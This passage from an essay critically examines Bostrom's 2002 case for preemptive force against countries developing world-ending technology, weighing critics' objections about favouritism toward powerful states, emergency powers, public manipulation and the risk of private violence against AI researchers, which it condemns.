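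Torres's description is more accurate if one takes Bostrom's definitions literally. His condition for attacking is a high probability of "existential catastrophe", which for him includes a permanent halt to technological progress, even if, as Cremer and Kemp point out, people went on living sustainably and fairly for a billion years. A coalition that read the rule this way could start the war Torres describes by attacking a government that was about to stop technological progress for good, even though nobody would die if the government succeeded. Bostrom probably didn't intend this, since his only example is about killing everyone, but he could have ruled it out by writing "extinction" instead.

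Dropping the words "high probability" would be even worse, because counting future people on only one side of the comparison could then justify an attack based on the slightest suspicion.

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, accused Torres of quoting selectively. Bostrom had called a collapse from which civilisation recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quoted this but left out the next sentence, which suggests that people should perhaps regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres replied that the phrase has almost no influence on the rest of Bostrom's thinking, while ideas such as maxipok strongly influence it. Torres also complained that Balwit was defending her boss.

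Balwit is right that Torres should have quoted the next sentence, but Torres is also right to ask what difference it makes. Expressing sympathy for the victims of a massacre doesn't protect them if it changes none of the author's recommendations. The qualifications in section 9.3 do change what Bostrom recommends, so leaving them out misrepresents him more seriously than leaving out that sentence.

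Balwit also objected that Torres treats academic philosophy as though it were direct advice to governments. This is a poor defence of section 9.3, because Bostrom placed that section under the heading "Implications for policy and ethics". Balwit didn't try to defend the section in her reply. She had written a passage on "Surveillance and Preemptive War" but cut it for length.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, conceded more, agreeing that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true". But he argued that newer versions of longtermism avoid them, especially the one in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential and wants people to spend a long time deciding together what that potential is. They could decide to stay on Earth and remain human, so nobody would have to fight for a posthuman future. Ord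 also warns readers not to think that such high stakes entitle them to do whatever it takes.

This only partly closes the gap in Bostrom's definition. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can protect humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They also note that Ord counts a world that completely gives up technological progress among the "desired dystopias", terrible futures that people had chosen. Someone looking for a reason to attack a country that opposed technology could still find one in Ord's book.

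Torres also claimed that longtermists would have to be willing to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons to prevent extinction, as in Häggström's example. Belfield answered that philosophers have long made this kind of objection to every theory that judges acts by their consequences, and that longtermists needn't hold such a theory. He added that other moral views can also lead to terrible acts in extreme enough cases. These replies are correct, but the people who would order an attack are not the philosophers who know them.

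The same difficulty affects Balwit's argument that longtermists are unusually careful not to cause harm. She mentions that many give to charity and avoid meat. She also argues that a dishonest autocrat could use almost any ideology as an excuse. But some ideas make better excuses than others, and the claim that everyone will die unless the government acts makes a very good excuse. Cremer and Kemp compare the danger to that of communism, which Stalin easily used to justify a brutal dictatorship, though Marx never intended it to. Singer made a similar comparison.

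### Responsible powers and "rogue nations"

Some critics see the argument as a story in which a benevolent great power disciplines everyone else. Bostrom does use the phrase "rogue nations", but more carefully than the politicians who made it famous. He puts it in quotation marks and lists such nations, along with hate groups and lone psychopaths, among those who would eventually get hold of assemblers. He calls the target of the attack the "offending country" and does not suggest that it is hostile.

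He is less careful about the attackers. They act for their "own and the common interest", and he never considers what happens when those interests conflict. For example, a coalition that had stopped every other country from building assemblers would have a very valuable monopoly, and so a strong motive to keep concluding that the defence against replicators wasn't ready.

The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods distrust anyone who claims to speak for humanity as a whole. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), they draw on the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who thought "humanity" could become an empty word that hides who has power over whom. Their example is a graph of world population that Bostrom published in 2013, with a caption in which he remarks that the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. Schuster and Woods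 accept that he isn't denying anyone's suffering, but they object to measuring a calamity by how much it changes a population curve. The same objection applies to an attack on a holdout, because the people killed wouldn't show up on the graph either.

Schuster and Woods also call Bostrom's demand for "preventive action" a "potentially militaristic claim". He makes the demand at the beginning of his paper, where he argues that humanity can't learn to deal with existential risks by trial and error. Preventive action in that sense could be peaceful, such as building telescopes to look for asteroids. Section 9.3 of his paper would have been much better evidence for their claim.

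The best argument against Bostrom's coalition is that rich and powerful countries create most of the danger. Cremer and Kemp write that the main sources of technological hazards are powerful states, their military industries and giant technology firms, and that these often control the means of surveillance as well. Torres adds that rich countries are almost entirely responsible for the rise in extinction risk, although everyone else would die too. If governments applied section 9.3 impartially, a group of poor countries could claim the right to force the United States to control its AI laboratories, but they have no means of doing so. In practice, the rule would therefore protect powerful states, whatever Bostrom intended.

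Belfield's reply to Torres strengthens this criticism. He thinks Bostrom was wrong to focus on individuals. Existential risks so far have come mainly from armed forces and large companies, and he expects the same of future ones. He was objecting to Bostrom's ideas about mass surveillance, but the point applies equally to section 9.3. Without the lone psychopaths, the remaining danger would come from governments, including those in the coalition.

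Beard and Torres connect such blind spots to the makeup of the field, whose members they describe as overwhelmingly white, male and English-speaking, and concentrated in a few wealthy universities. They note that they partly fit this description themselves. They suggest that people whose countries suffered colonisation and slavery may find it callous when scholars from the same European traditions offer to save the human race. The field's makeup may help explain why Bostrom didn't ask whether the country with the leading laboratory should be the first to face inspection. But it doesn't make any of his premises false, since a replicator would be just as deadly whoever had predicted it.

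Defenders can answer that states already use force to stop the spread of dangerous weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, two decades before Bostrom wrote, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without a theory of existential risk. Neither operation would have met his conditions, so governments would have attacked less often if they had followed his rule instead of their own.

That is a good answer to the claim that Bostrom made war easier to justify, but it doesn't help much with the charge of favouritism. Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, attacked a country that had signed it. The treaty also requires its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, yet more than fifty years later all five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons. Bostrom's supporters can cite these attacks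 to show that his proposal isn't unusual, but the attacks also give critics evidence of how unequally states would apply it.

The American and Israeli governments said these attacks were meant to protect their own countries and allies, not to prevent human extinction. Their official justifications show no sign that they relied on Bostrom's argument, though it could still have influenced officials who didn't cite it. The wider study of existential risk has reached governments. Cremer and Kemp mention three examples, none involving a threat of force: a report by the UN Secretary-General that refers to existential risks, a reference to Ord by Boris Johnson when he was British prime minister, and a think tank that passes researchers' advice to the British government.

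### Preparing the public

Bostrom wanted democracies to accept the moral case for an attack before a crisis came, but this could also make unjustified attacks easier. Ordinary voters can judge whether it would be right to attack a country to save humanity without being able to find out whether its laboratories contain an assembler. Once they have accepted the principle, a government only has to mislead them about the facts to win their support for an unjustified attack.

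As an invented example, suppose that a democracy faces 20 such crises and the danger is real in only one. If nobody has prepared the public, the government attacks 40 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. Preparing the public raises these figures to 90 and 30 per cent. On average, this adds 0.5 justified attacks and 3.8 unjustified ones. Saving humanity even half the time might be worth several mistaken raids that killed a few hundred people each, but not if the mistaken attacks were likely to cause a nuclear war.

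Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which rulers respond to a threat by taking emergency powers that they then keep. For example, the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and the surveillance it permitted lasted for years. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the government had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This might be partly because badly run countries both give their leaders more powers and cope worse with disasters.

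Their most relevant example is nuclear weapons. Because a Soviet attack could have arrived within minutes, the United States gave the president sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up his telephone and in 25 minutes "seventy million people will be dead". The threat of nuclear war also led to far greater secrecy, which made it harder for citizens to check what their government was doing. A race to build superintelligence would give governments the same reasons to let a few people decide quickly and in secret. Public support for the principle of attacking would then offer no protection, because the public wouldn't see the evidence until afterwards.

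Cremer and Kemp also doubt that governments need such drastic measures, because states have given up dangerous technologies before. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such methods, and Cremer and Kemp think it successfully discouraged further research. Some treaties do work without threats of war, but weather modification had never been a very effective weapon, so governments gave up little. Bostrom, by contrast, was worried about a technology that every country would want for its factories.

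Discussing the subject early also has some merit. Without that discussion, a few officials will have to decide during a crisis, with no agreed limits on what they may do. Bostrom's conditions could help the public resist a bad war, as long as people learned them along with his conclusion. For example, someone who applied them in 2002 would have asked how Iraq threatened humanity's survival and received no good answer.

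People forget an argument's conditions more easily than its conclusion. Vice misreported Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes as a proposal for nuclear threats, and Cremer and Kemp left two of Bostrom's main conditions out of an academic chapter. If journalists and scholars miss the qualifications when they have time to check the text, frightened voters will probably miss them too.

Cremer and Kemp also want the public involved early, but they would let assemblies of ordinary citizens hear the arguments for proposals to reduce existential risk and decide whether to reject them. They think such an assembly would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a minuscule improvement in humanity's long-term prospects, and they cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. Bostrom, by contrast, wrote as though the moral question was settled and the public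 only needed to understand the answer.

Citizens might be less peaceful than Cremer and Kemp hope. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey that asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started. About 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it avoided an invasion likely to kill 20,000 American soldiers. An assembly would have more time to think than survey respondents, but if its members came only from the attacking country, it would still leave out the people the attack would kill.

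### Private violence

Bostrom reserves force for "a powerful nation or a coalition of states", but his reasons for using it don't depend on who the attacker is. Someone who believed that a laboratory was about to destroy the world, and that governments had refused to stop it, might conclude that the responsibility to act had passed to him.

Schuster and Woods imagine a similar situation, in which several groups, each convinced of a different emergency, use "extrajudicial and preemptive methods" against people they consider dangerous. They were criticising Torres's earlier work, not section 9.3. Before turning against longtermism, Torres had urged researchers to study the kinds of people who might destroy the world if they could, including apocalyptic terrorists and violent environmentalists. Schuster and Woods worried that a list of such people could justify mass surveillance and imprisonment,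 and might lump together those who merely write about the end of the world and those who would cause it.

At least one group has already attacked scientists partly out of fear of replicators. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a Mexican university. An extremist group, Individuals Tending Towards Savagery, claimed responsibility and warned in its manifesto that self-copying nanomachines might escape human control. The group admired the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign against modern technology had killed three people. Both turned to violence without Bostrom's argument, and he would not have accepted their reasoning, since they were hostile to technological civilisation itself.

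A private attack couldn't achieve what Bostrom wanted, because a private attacker can't inspect a country or negotiate a treaty. Killing a few engineers would leave their research intact and their colleagues better guarded. It would probably also make the public less willing to listen to anyone who warned about the same danger.

The number of potential attackers matters too. Only a few governments could carry out the attack Bostrom described, but millions of people can read an argument for it. If a million people read it and one in 100,000 wrongly concluded that they should use violence themselves, ten people would reach that conclusion. This is the unilateralist's curse on a much larger scale, and a vote among governments could not restrain these people.

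People who want governments to enforce limits on AI have rejected private violence, mostly because they think it wouldn't work. Yudkowsky has compared it to killing puppies because one's child has cancer, which won't cure the child however sure the parents are of the diagnosis. He and his colleagues want a treaty because they think stopping one company would only let another continue. Under MIRI's draft agreement, only member governments may use force.

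In November 2025, Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, announced that one of its members had assaulted another and renounced non-violence. The group feared that he might try to harm employees of AI companies, so it alerted the police and the companies, and it restated its own commitment to non-violence. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices.

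Statements like these can't guarantee that nobody will act alone. Someone who hears that a few companies are about to kill everyone, and that no government will stop them, may ignore the advice that follows. People who sincerely believe in the danger shouldn't keep quiet because of this risk, any more than climate scientists should because someone might blow up a pipeline. But the risk does give them a reason to explain why private violence wouldn't work, as well as to condemn it. Bostrom did neither in section 9.3, perhaps because in 2002 hardly anyone outside a few mailing lists was likely to read it.
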